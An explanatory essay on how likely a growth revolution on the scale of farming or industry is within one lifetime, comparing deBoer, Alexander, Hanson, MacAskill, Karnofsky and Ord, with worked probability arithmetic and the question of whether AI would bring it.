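# The chance of a technological revolution within a human lifetime, and the chance that AI brings it

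## The question and the arithmetic behind it

A technological revolution, in the economic sense, is a lasting change in how fast the world economy grows, as large as the change that farming or industry brought. Most accounts of human history include two. Economists, philosophers and essayists have tried to estimate from that short record how likely a third is within one lifetime. People now ask mostly because they think artificial intelligence may bring it about.

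In 2024 the essayist Freddie deBoer asked in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* how likely it is that a 100-year lifespan overlaps the most important period in 300,000 years of human existence. Dividing 100 by 300,000 gives about 0.03 percent (deBoer misplaced the decimal point and printed .33 percent). In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander put the chance of living through a change on the scale of agriculture or industry at about 30 percent, because he counts technological and economic progress instead of years.

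Alexander and deBoer accept the same history, but their figures differ by a factor of about 900. Most of the difference arises because Alexander measures a lifetime by its share of progress and deBoer by its share of years. Alexander puts roughly 15 percent of all progress so far in one lifetime, which is about 450 times the 0.03 percent of human history's years that deBoer puts there. The remaining factor of two arises because deBoer asks about the single most important period, while Alexander asks about any change of a size that has occurred twice, and so doubles his 15 percent.

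### The two revolutions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives figures for early population growth in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). People and their ancestors lived by hunting and gathering for roughly two million years, and their population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, an average of one doubling every 250,000 years. About 10,000 years ago, a few of those 4 million settled down to farm, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years.

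For most of seven millennia, world output doubled about every 900 years. With the industrial revolution, in the past few centuries, it doubled faster and faster, approaching a new steady pace of about once every 15 years. Under farming, new productive ability mostly led to more people living near subsistence, but in the last century or two wealth has grown faster than population.

| Way of living | Began | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up |
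|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% | |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | 0.08% | about 250 times |
| Industry | a few centuries ago | about 15 years | 4.7% | about 60 times |

The doubling times and speed-ups are Hanson's, and the yearly rates follow from the doubling times. A doubling every 20 years, or 3.5 percent a year, is a more cautious figure for the present.

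Nobody measured output in 3000 BC. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) relies mainly on a series that the economic historian Brad De Long built from old population estimates, assuming that consumption per head stayed roughly constant for most of history. The data cover two million years with 54 points. The dates of the transitions are also imprecise. In one of Hanson's fitted curves, the farming economy overtakes the hunting economy only around 4700 BC, several thousand years after the first farmers, and industry takes over only in 1903. Because the farming transition took a few millennia and the industrial one a few centuries, "a revolution within a lifetime" has to refer to a specific part of the process. Alexander suggests the start or the peak. The start is easier to reason about, though people living through it may not recognise it.

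Hanson calls a switch of this kind a singularity, meaning "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by very rapid change. Other writers use the word for a point where a mathematical quantity becomes infinite, or for machines that improve themselves without limit, but Hanson's definition requires neither.

Measuring a revolution by how much it speeds up growth sets a high bar. If the next switch multiplied the pace of growth by 60 to 250, as the last two did, an economy that doubles every 15 years would end up doubling every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's article has "from a week to a month", which does not quite follow from his own numbers.) Explosive growth commonly means that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles every 2.6 years, which is only about eight times the present pace. So a forecast of explosive growth is for a smaller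 speed-up than either past revolution brought. The past may also not contain separate switches at all. Holden Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the same record could reflect one continuous acceleration.

### From a record to a probability

An estimate from this record requires a base rate, meaning how often revolutions have occurred per unit of some quantity, such as calendar time, the number of people born, or growth in output. That quantity is the clock, and a person who chooses one assumes that revolutions are evenly spread along it. Alexander's example for calendar time is asteroid strikes, which arrive at the same rate whether the Earth holds ten thousand people or eight billion. For the greatest playwright in history, he would count people. The main dispute is over which clock suits technological revolutions.

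A hazard is the chance that the next short period brings a revolution, given that none has come yet. Suppose the hazard is constant along the chosen clock, so that a long wait makes a revolution neither more nor less due. Write r for the rate per unit of the clock and t for the number of units in the period. Cut the period into n short slices. Each slice passes without a revolution with probability 1 − rt/n, so all of them do with probability (1 − rt/n)^n, and as the slices shrink this approaches exp(−rt). The chance of at least one revolution is therefore

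P = 1 − exp(−r × t)

When r × t is small, P is almost equal to r × t. As r × t grows, P falls further below it, because a period with more than one revolution counts only once.

The same reasoning turns a figure for a lifetime into a figure for a decade. Let B be the chance of a revolution in a lifetime of 80 years and D the chance in any one decade. Getting through the lifetime without one means getting through eight decades without one, so (1 − D)^8 = 1 − B, and

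D = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/8)

| Chance in a lifetime | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.04% | 2,600 years | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.13% | 760 years | 1.3% |
| 30% | 0.45% | 220 years | 4.4% |
| 50% | 0.87% | 115 years | 8.3% |

Dividing by eight is accurate enough in the top row, but in the bottom row it gives 6.25 percent, which is too low. Even someone who thinks a revolution in her lifetime is as likely as not, and has no other information, should put the chance of one in the next ten years at about one in twelve.

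The table uses calendar time, but it also works when time is counted in doublings of output instead, as long as growth stays steady. If output doubles every 20 years, a lifetime contains four doublings, and the 30 percent row corresponds to a rate of about 0.09 per doubling. If growth sped up, each decade would contain more doublings, and the estimates based on calendar time would be too low.

Both formulas treat the rate as known, but it has to be estimated from only two events. If the hazard is constant, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times it, roughly a thirtyfold range. That range is still small next to the factor of 450 that comes from changing the clock, so more careful statistics on the same two cases will not settle the disagreement.

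The conversion from a lifetime to a decade also gives a figure that is a little too low for anyone unsure of the rate. Suppose someone gives even odds to two possibilities: either growth has reached its limits and no further revolution can occur, or the chance of one is 60 percent per lifetime. Her overall lifetime figure is 30 percent, but her figure for the next decade should be 5.4 percent rather than the 4.4 percent in the table. Each decade without a revolution would make her more confident that growth has reached its limits, so more of her 30 percent falls in the early decades. The error in this case is only one percentage point.

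A credence is a person's degree of belief, stated as a probability. A prior is the credence they have before looking at specific evidence, in this case evidence about what current AI can do. Any figure in the table above that comes from the historical record alone is a prior. Alexander describes priors as "easy-come, easy-go". He says the prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05 percent, but a baby who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should abandon that figure at once.

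### Three questions that people run together

DeBoer shifts within two sentences from the odds of living during "the most important period in human history" to the odds of living during "a particularly important period" at all. These are different questions, and people confuse them with a third question about AI.

Whether any revolution comes within a given period is a question about growth, and Hanson treats it that way in his 1998 paper. He extrapolates from how much the economy grew in each era and how much faster each new era grew than the last, and he assumes nothing about computers in the calculation.

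The chance of an AI revolution also depends on the attribution credence, which is the probability that AI would cause the next revolution if one comes in the period. Someone who puts 30 percent on a revolution in her lifetime, and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that AI would cause it, has a 20 percent credence in an AI revolution. Hanson argues on separate grounds that machine intelligence is the most likely cause. In rich countries about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages, so a technology that replaces labour could change the whole economy. Radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of the capital used in manufacturing, which he puts at less than 10 percent of the US economy.

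A person may also believe that the AI that companies are building today is already the start of a revolution. Her probability for that is an identification credence. She can't simply multiply it by the base rate, because believing that a revolution has started also affects how likely she should think a revolution is.

To call a period the most important in history is to rank it above all others. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tried to define this idea precisely. He calls a time influential according to how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later. Under this definition, the hinge claim is that the present is the most influential time ever, which MacAskill thinks is quite unlikely. Mogensen (2022), in *The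 Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that even this definition leaves important ambiguities.

Only one period can be the most influential, however influence is defined. A span of 300,000 years contains 3,750 lifetimes of 80 years, and their probabilities of being the most influential must add up to one. The probabilities of a technological revolution in each lifetime don't have to, because there can be more than one revolution, and two have already occurred. A revolution also doesn't necessarily make its own time influential in MacAskill's sense. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who has the chance to shape the entire human future but no means of knowing it. That person lives at a pivotal moment but not an influential one. The first farmers may have been in a similar position.

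So a person can think there is a 30 percent chance of a revolution in her lifetime and almost no chance that she lives at the hinge of history. In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, his reply to Alexander, deBoer writes that people are "definitionally more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary". She can agree with that part of his reply, since her estimate leaves a 70 percent chance of an ordinary lifetime.

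### What each position counts

DeBoer counts years. Every century gets the same share of the probability, whether it falls in the Old Stone Age or now.

Alexander measures progress by the logarithm of world output or of productivity, so a tenfold rise counts the same whenever it happens. He then asks how much of the total falls within one lifetime.

Hanson also looks at output on a logarithmic scale, but he focuses on how many times it doubled in each era before the next one began, and how many doublings the industrial era has already had. He is less sure of the resulting forecast than his magazine article suggests. The published opening has him "expect" a discontinuity larger than the last two. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he said this was put "a bit too boldly" and gave the wording of his last draft, in which such a change "may" come.

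Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) uses the number of past attempts to build AI to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as software that can match any human at practically every cognitive task without costing more than the human would. The count starts in 1956, when a gathering at Dartmouth College launched the field. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the basic model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Other versions count research effort or computing power instead. Davidson's probabilities are for AGI, so they apply to a technological revolution only if AGI would speed up economic growth as much as farming or industry did.

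## The view that one's own lifetime is probably ordinary

DeBoer named his principle after the Copernican Principle in cosmology, the assumption that humans are not privileged observers of the universe. He thinks people once believed that the Earth was at the centre of everything partly because of religion and partly because of psychology. People experience everything through their own consciousness, so they are inclined to think they are special. He thinks they make the same mistake about time, and that anyone who writes about current affairs, especially AI, should start by assuming that the present is not a particularly important period.

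He chose the figure of 300,000 years to favor the opposing view. It combines about 250,000 years of human history with a cautious guess that humanity will last another 50,000. He says the true span could easily be a million years, which would reduce the share covered by a 100-year life from 0.033 percent to 0.01 percent.

DeBoer accepts that special times occur, but he says that the claim to be living in one is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, partly because nearly everyone overrates their own era. This is the strongest part of his case. If turning points are rare and people often imagine them, most people who believe they are living through one will be wrong.

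He says that only about 7 percent of all humans who have ever existed are alive now, to show that humanity is less concentrated in the present than people suppose. But that share is about 200 times the one he gets by counting years, so it weakens his argument.

### How low the odds start

MacAskill counts people instead of years, and his figures are far smaller. He tests the claim that people alive today are "among the very most influential people ever" in a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which a person should set her priors as if she were a random member of the relevant group. For example, a woman in Scotland who knows nothing about how funny she is should put her chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

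MacAskill then applies the rule to all future people. He estimates that there will be a trillion trillion of them if people settle a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, which would make the chance of being among the million most influential one in a million trillion. If there are only a hundred trillion, the chance is one in 100 million.

Only very strong evidence could overcome a prior this low. The usual measure of strength is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Going from one in 100 million to one in ten requires a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill writes that a randomised trial that only just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as "decisive". When he wrote, the case for living at the hinge of history consisted of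 informal arguments about the future, with little data behind them.

MacAskill's tiny figures depend on the assumption of a long future. Mogensen points out that someone who is unsure how many people will ever live should calculate the chance for each possible number and then average the results. Short futures dominate that average. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. A million people are one in 7,700 of that generation, so this possibility alone gives a chance of one in 77,000, more than ten trillion times his lowest figure. This is an odd reason to think the chance is higher, though, because the whole increase comes from a future in which no later people exist who could be more influential.

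The same premise can also support a much grimmer conclusion, that humanity will probably die out soon. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, supposes that 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon and 100 trillion if it survives, and that 10 billion of them live through the present dangerous period. Those 10 billion are 10 percent of everyone in the short history and 0.01 percent in the long one, so a randomly chosen person is 1,000 times more likely to be among them if the history is short. Someone who began 95 percent sure that humanity would survive should drop to 1.9 percent on learning that she is one of them. She can avoid this conclusion by deciding that people today have little power over the long run, which is close to deBoer's view, but the improbability of being important is not a reason to prefer one conclusion over the other.

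The random-sampling rule is also hard to reconcile with what MacAskill believes about the past. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most one in 100,000. Yet MacAskill thinks, based on ordinary historical evidence, that people today are more influential than those of any earlier time. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice came from piles of straw, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. MacAskill expects knowledge to keep growing, which is another of his reasons for thinking that the most influential people are yet to be born. But if he is right about the past, a few historical facts can be enough to overcome a prior of one in 100,000.

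He also concedes a good deal on economic growth. If world output grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times today's output, so growth at today's pace must be a brief episode. He says that anyone who sees at least a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in such an episode should see at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, 10 percent is one in 1,000 for each.

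Karnofsky reaches the same figure in a different way in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He first quantifies the sceptic's case. People have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and the prior probability that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

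He replies that the centuries are not alike. For most of human existence there were few people and their technology hardly improved. He thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to see a 10 percent chance of this within the next 100 centuries. Either way, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. Some will reject the premise; deBoer, for example, thinks humans will never colonise the stars. And 1 in 1,000 is much higher than 1 in 10 million, but no higher than the top of the sceptic's first range.

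Karnofsky estimates a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century. He admits that the prior is still about a hundred times too low for that, "so there's still a burden of proof". Getting from 1 in 1,000 to his estimate requires a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430, which is above the "decisive" threshold but far below 10 million. He looks for some of this evidence in Davidson's report on the effort spent on AI and in other unusual features of the present, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history.

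### Why a revolution is a smaller claim

All of these odds concern the most important time, or the most important people. Karnofsky's figures show roughly how much more that requires than a revolution. He gives about a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. If it comes, he gives at least a 50 percent chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he gives at least a 50 percent chance that whatever replaces them could create a galaxy-wide civilisation that stays stable for billions of years. Multiplying these figures gives about a third for the first two steps and a sixth for all three, which is roughly his 15 to 30 percent.

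His prior of 1 in 1,000 is for the launch of that galactic civilisation, and it puts no limit on how common revolutions are. If one came every 400 years on average, an 80-year lifetime would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. To conclude that a revolution in his own lifetime is unlikely, deBoer needs two more premises. The first, which the historical record supports, is that revolutions are rare, and the second is that the chance of one in a given period should be estimated from the period's length in years.

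### Where the count begins

Given both premises, the chance of a revolution within an 80-year lifetime is two revolutions divided by the number of years in the record, multiplied by 80. The result depends heavily on where the record starts. The dates for modern humans below are the ones Karnofsky uses, and the two-million-year figure is Hanson's.

| Start of the count | Years | Chance in 80 years | Chance in a decade |
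|---|---|---|---|
| First hunter-gatherers, including human ancestors | 2 million | 0.008% | 0.001% |
| Anatomically modern humans | 300,000 | 0.05% | 0.007% |
| Behaviourally modern humans | 50,000 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Shortly before farming | 12,000 | 1.3% | 0.17% |

Counting from 12,000 years ago instead of 300,000 years ago makes the estimated chance of a revolution within a lifetime 25 times as high, because it leaves out 288,000 years without a revolution while the number of revolutions stays the same.

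Starting the count just before farming inflates the rate, because it guarantees that the first revolution falls inside the period. Counting only the Industrial Revolution over the same period lowers the lifetime figure to about 0.7 percent. Starting with the first modern humans makes the rate too low, because it treats a year when at most a few million people lived by hunting and gathering as just as likely to produce a revolution as a year with eight billion people.

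The longer counts also fit the record badly. If a revolution were equally likely in each of the 300,000 years, the chance that both would fall in the last 12,000 is 4 percent of 4 percent, or 1 in 625. The two events may not be independent, since industry may have been possible only after farming, but the chance for farming alone is still only 4 percent. The 12,000-year count doesn't have this problem, because farming came near its start and industry near its end, and two events are too few to show whether the rate changed over that period.

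So 1.3 percent is the more defensible of the calendar figures. It is right for someone alive today only if the present is like an average year since farming began. Alexander argues that it isn't, because much more progress happens in a year now than in the past.

The starting date also changes how much evidence counts as "extraordinary". Raising 1.3 percent to an even chance takes a Bayes factor of about 75, while raising 0.05 percent takes about 1,900. A sceptic who uses calendar time can fairly ask for strong evidence of a revolution, but not for the factor of 10 million, which applies to the claim about the hinge of history.

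### The warning about bias

DeBoer's warning about bias holds whichever clock is right. MacAskill illustrates the problem using a pack of cards. Any particular order has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet a person who sees a jumbled row of cards is right to trust what she sees. If the cards are in perfect order, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that is plausible and would make perfect order likely. MacAskill calls the belief that one lives at the hinge of history "fishy" for a similar reason, since poor reasoning could easily produce it.

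He suggests two ways the reasoning might go wrong. Present events are vivid, while people take past ones for granted and can't picture future ones. And people who want the world to do more about extinction risk, himself included, have a motive to overstate the danger. His example of the first is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward because Qin did go on to unify China, and emperors ruled there into the twentieth century. Li Si exaggerated, but he was right that a very large change was within reach.

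Some invented numbers show how much the bias matters. Suppose that people feel they are on the brink of a revolution in one out of ten ordinary lifetimes, and always feel it when they really are. The feeling then has a Bayes factor of 10, which would raise a prior of 1.3 percent to about 12 percent, and a prior of 0.05 percent to about 0.5 percent. If the feeling is nearly universal, as deBoer believes, it provides almost no evidence. Measurements of what AI systems can do, or of how fast output is growing, don't lose their value in this way, although people can still be biased in how they read them.

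People may also be biased towards seeing their own time as ordinary. Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) compares AI with the printing press and the upheavals that followed it, and suggests that most people are psychologically unable to imagine living in "moving history". DeBoer himself, in his reply to Alexander, says that people adapt until the extraordinary seems mundane. If that is right, people living through a revolution might not notice it, so the sense that life is going on as usual is also weak evidence that no revolution is under way.

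Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and Karnofsky distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't. Someone who always assumes that her own time is ordinary would be right in nearly every lifetime, but wrong in the few where the answer matters most. DeBoer's demand for extraordinary evidence avoids this problem only if he is willing to say what evidence would be enough.

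MacAskill has since changed his mind about AI. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and that recent progress in AI was one reason for his new focus. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This view is compatible with his argument about priors, because he always allowed that strong enough evidence could outweigh a low prior.

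## The view that progress should be counted instead of time

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that deBoer is wrong to treat the years of human history as interchangeable. The closest humanity has come to destroying itself in 300,000 years was probably the Soviet false missile alarm of 1983, and Alexander thinks the biggest climate shock is happening now. Both fall within deBoer's lifetime, which would be a remarkable coincidence if all centuries were alike. The climate example is shaky, since Alexander admits in a footnote that a larger change took place about 130,000 years ago, which he sets aside because it was gradual. But his point doesn't depend on that example, because a new doomsday weapon was more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in the century after 184,500 BC, when nobody could have built one.

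He thinks progress is a better clock for inventions than years or people. A revolution like farming or industry belongs with inventions, so he asks what share of all progress so far happens within one lifetime.

### The argument Alexander adapts

Alexander says his argument is loosely based on one by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, but he doesn't say where Ord made it. The likely source is a comment under MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a blog post that preceded his paper on the hinge of history. Ord objected to spreading the probability evenly over all future centuries. Some pivotal events, such as extinction, can happen only once. An early one rules out any later one, so the probability should shrink over time.

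He used Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance p in every period, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. The chance of getting through n periods without the event is the average of (1 − p)^n over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). For n + 1 periods it is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of getting through one more period, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that the event comes in that period is

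1/(n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no such event has happened yet, the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord then measured history in completed lifetimes instead of centuries. He estimated that a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he treated the next century as a twentieth of human history. That raised the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 under his preferred starting assumption about p.

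MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule depends heavily on where the count begins. Counting from the first mammals, the first cities or the start of the information age gives very different answers. Ord answered that the starting point matters much less when counting people, because populations were so small for so long. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he conceded that his rule does give strange results when applied to the past. When the count is in centuries, the rule implies that the pivotal event had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of not having happened already.

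Alexander avoids this second problem because revolutions can recur and two have occurred, but he runs into the first. Ord's comments don't include a clock based on economic output. Alexander chose to use one, which makes the starting point important again.

### People as a clock

Alexander uses deBoer's figure that 7 percent of all humans who ever lived are alive now. This agrees with *How many people have ever lived on earth* by the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation, which estimates that there have been 117 billion births. The early part of that total is guesswork. PRB says the estimate may be too low, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* says it is far too low. A higher total would make the share of people alive today smaller. What We Owe the Future's *The scope of human experience* (2023), a background note to a book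 by MacAskill, puts the share at close to one in ten.

Neither Ord nor Alexander uses a count of people to estimate the chance of a revolution, but the count can be used that way. At about 130 million births a year, the next 80 years will bring roughly 10 billion births, equal to 9 percent of all births so far. If there were two revolutions in the first 117 billion births, and the chance of a revolution per birth is constant, the chance of at least one in the next 80 years is 16 percent.

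Someone who thinks revolutions come from people trying things out should count years of life rather than births, because counting births gives a baby who died in its first week as much weight as an adult who farmed for 40 years. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the funnel of human experience* (2018) counts the years people have lived since 50,000 BC. It finds that people now alive have lived 15 percent of those years, and that half of them have been lived since 1309.

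Counting the years people have lived gives a much higher estimate. If the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 were 30 years old on average, they had lived a combined 230 billion years or so, which brings the total for all of history to about 1.5 trillion. At today's population, people will live another 660 billion years by the 2100s, or 43 percent of the total so far. With two revolutions in 1.5 trillion years of life, the chance of another in the next 80 calendar years is about 58 percent. This is higher than 16 percent because people used to die so young that most births added few years to the total.

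The historical record doesn't rule out measuring time by the total number of years people have lived. Farming began within the first tenth of those years and industry somewhat after the midpoint, which is unremarkable for two events scattered at random. The measure's weakness is its assumption that a year of life in 3000 BC was as likely to start a revolution as a year of life now, whatever people knew then. Alexander sets this measure aside for technology without testing it. He may be right to, but a sceptic who rejects his measure of progress and uses this one instead could reach a higher estimate than his.

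### Progress as a clock

Alexander first measures progress by world output, which rose, after inflation, from about $40 trillion a year at deBoer's birth to about $120 trillion in 2024. By this measure, two-thirds of all economic progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime. Alexander rejects the measure because it makes recent changes look too important. If farming raised a harvest from 10 bushels of corn to 100, and a new tractor raised it from 10,000 to 10,100, both would add about the same number of bushels, but nobody would call the tractor as important.

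The record supports him on this. Farming and industry both began when the world produced about 1 percent of what it produces now, or less. If every dollar of growth were equally likely to bring a revolution, the chance that both came in the first 1 percent of growth would be 1 in 10,000.

So Alexander takes the logarithm of output, which gives every doubling the same weight. On this scale, about 20 percent of all progress has happened during deBoer's lifetime. DeBoer had already objected that technology has advanced more slowly since the middle of the twentieth century, so Alexander repeats the calculation with total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. He estimates by eye from a graph that 35 percent of the rise in productivity happened during deBoer's lifetime, or 15 percent on a logarithmic scale.

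He puts the chance that the greatest single advance in history so far falls in deBoer's lifetime at 15 percent. In the published post he calls this his "best guess", while in the version emailed to Astral Codex Ten subscribers he called it "a conservative number". He then doubles it to about 30 percent because changes as large as farming and industry have happened twice.

Doubling 15 percent to get 30 counts a lifetime with two revolutions twice. Two independent chances of 15 percent give 1 − 0.85², or 28 percent, and the formula for a constant hazard gives 26 percent. Both are close enough to 30 percent that the difference doesn't matter. Ord's method, which uses Laplace's rule, gives a similar result. If an event has happened s times in n periods, the rule gives a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the next period. If one lifetime contains 15 percent of all progress, history contains about 6.7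 periods with that much progress, and two revolutions in 6.7 periods give about 35 percent. Without the added 1 and 2, the formula gives 2/6.7, which is Alexander's 30 percent.

Alexander's own sanity check is that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago. This is weaker than it looks, because a count that begins with a revolution is bound to contain one. There have been none in the lifetimes since, and Laplace's rule for no events in three and a half lifetimes gives an 18 percent chance of one in the next.

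### Where the output series starts

The larger problem is the 20 percent figure. Output tripled in deBoer's lifetime, which is 1.58 doublings. If that were 20 percent of all the doublings in history, there would have been only 7.9 of them, and world output would have grown about 240-fold since the series began.

That is far too little growth for a series that starts with the first farmers. World population has grown about 2,000-fold since then, from 4 million to 8.2 billion, which is 11 doublings without counting any rise in output per person. Alexander doesn't name his output series, but it must start long after farming did. His productivity series almost certainly does too, because the records of work and capital needed to estimate productivity exist only for recent centuries.

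So he divides by the progress of a period that contains one revolution and then multiplies by two. The count should include farming as well as industry only if the series is long enough to cover both.

Few long series of world output exist. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) considers only two, by De Long and by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, which draws on Maddison's figures, starts in year 1 and so leaves out the beginning of farming. The series in De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998) goes back far enough to include it, and Hanson mainly relies on this series. De Long built it from population estimates, so for most of history the number of doublings in output is close to the number of doublings in population.

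Hanson's series is even longer, with 26.4 doublings. A tripling is 6 percent of that, and multiplying this by two, as Alexander does, gives about 12 percent instead of 30. The early ages matter on a logarithmic scale even though few people lived in them, so Ord could no longer dismiss them for that reason. Population growth among hunter-gatherers alone accounts for 8.6 doublings, a third of Hanson's total.

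### Forty-three years or eighty

Another hidden input, the length of a lifetime, moves the estimate the other way. Alexander presents 30 percent as the chance of a revolution "during your lifetime", but his shares cover only deBoer's life so far, about 43 years. A 30 percent chance over 43 years is about 8 percent per decade, compared with 4.4 percent when spread over 80 years, as in the earlier conversion. At the higher rate, an 80-year life would have a 48 percent chance of containing a revolution.

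The table corrects for both inputs. It uses the constant-hazard formula and assumes that output keeps doubling every 27 years, as it did in deBoer's lifetime. The row that starts shortly before farming assumes that output per person has grown about sixteenfold since then, which adds four doublings to the 11 from population growth. Only the 30 percent in the first row is Alexander's figure.

| Output series | Doublings so far | Revolutions counted | Chance in 43 years | Chance in 80 years | Chance in a decade |
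|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's estimate as it stands | | 2 | 30% | 48% | 8.0% |
| Series implied by his 20 percent | 7.9 | 1 | 18% | 31% | 4.5% |
| From shortly before farming | about 15 | 2 | 19% | 33% | 4.8% |
| Hanson's series, from two million years ago | 26.4 | 2 | 11% | 20% | 2.8% |

Alexander's method, applied consistently, gives 20 to 33 percent for a full 80-year lifetime, depending on the starting point. His estimate of 30 percent falls within that range because his two mistakes nearly cancel. Counting a revolution that lies outside the series makes the estimate too high, and using half a lifetime makes it too low. He warned in a footnote that the difference between a lifespan and a lifespan so far could change the result by a factor of two or three, and the corrections change it by no more than that.

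### From a share of the past to a forecast

These shares all describe the past. If the greatest advance in history had come at a random point on the scale of progress, it would have had a 15 percent chance of falling in deBoer's lifetime, and deBoer can check whether it did. To turn the share into a forecast, Alexander has to assume that future progress will bring revolutions as often as past progress did, and that the next lifetime will contain as much progress as the last.

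There is some reason to believe the first assumption, because inventions build on earlier ones. A society that has doubled what it can make has had more chances to find something that changes how fast it grows. But two cases can't show that the supply of such discoveries is unlimited. Perhaps learning to grow food and learning to replace muscle with fuel were the only changes of that size available. A 25 percent chance of this would lower the 80-year range from 20–33 percent to 15–25 percent.

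Someone who doubts that progress should be counted instead of time can still give that view some weight. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a person who is 90 percent sure of MacAskill's way of setting the prior and 10 percent sure of Ord's should still end up with about a tenth of Ord's figure, or 1 in 200. Similarly, someone who puts 90 percent weight on the calendar count since farming, which gives a 1.3 percent chance per lifetime, and 10 percent on Alexander's 30 percent should estimate the chance of a revolution in her lifetime at about 4 percent. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from Alexander's estimate.

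### If progress has slowed

DeBoer challenges the second assumption in his reply to Alexander. He grants Alexander's productivity figures for the sake of argument, but says technology has advanced much more slowly in the last 50 years than in the 100 before. He asks why progress, having slowed this much, shouldn't slow further.

DeBoer relies mainly on *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, in which the economist Robert Gordon contrasts the century from 1870 to 1970 with the years since. By deBoer's account, Gordon goes through the American economy part by part, showing that productivity growth slowed and explaining why. DeBoer adds that most modern advances, from electricity and cars to fertiliser, came from cheap and reliable fossil fuels. If so, much of the fast growth came from a single source, which people can't discover again.

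He illustrates the slowdown with two time travellers. An American who went from 1910 to 1960 would find that most homes had gained plumbing, electric light, a refrigerator, a car and a telephone. One who went from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of the same things. Infant mortality fell from about 15 percent to 2.6 percent in the first period, and to 0.6 percent in the second.

DeBoer compares these falls by subtraction, and by that measure the first was six times as large. But infant deaths fell to about a sixth of their starting level in the first period and to less than a quarter in the second, so on a logarithmic scale the second period achieved more than 80 percent as much as the first. The disagreement about the tractor is the same. A parent in 1910 had much more to gain than a parent in 1960, and deBoer is right about how people's lives changed, but the ability to improve things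 didn't necessarily slow by the same amount. His examples of plumbing and electricity are harder to answer this way, because once nearly every home has them, there is little left to gain on any scale.

Some of the slowdown also doesn't show up in Alexander's output figures. World population grew from about 4.5 billion to about 8.1 billion in deBoer's lifetime, which accounts for more than half of the tripling in output on a logarithmic scale. Part of the rest came from poorer countries adopting technology that richer ones already had. Gordon's evidence is about the United States, where most new technology was already in use, so it is consistent with continued rapid growth in world output.

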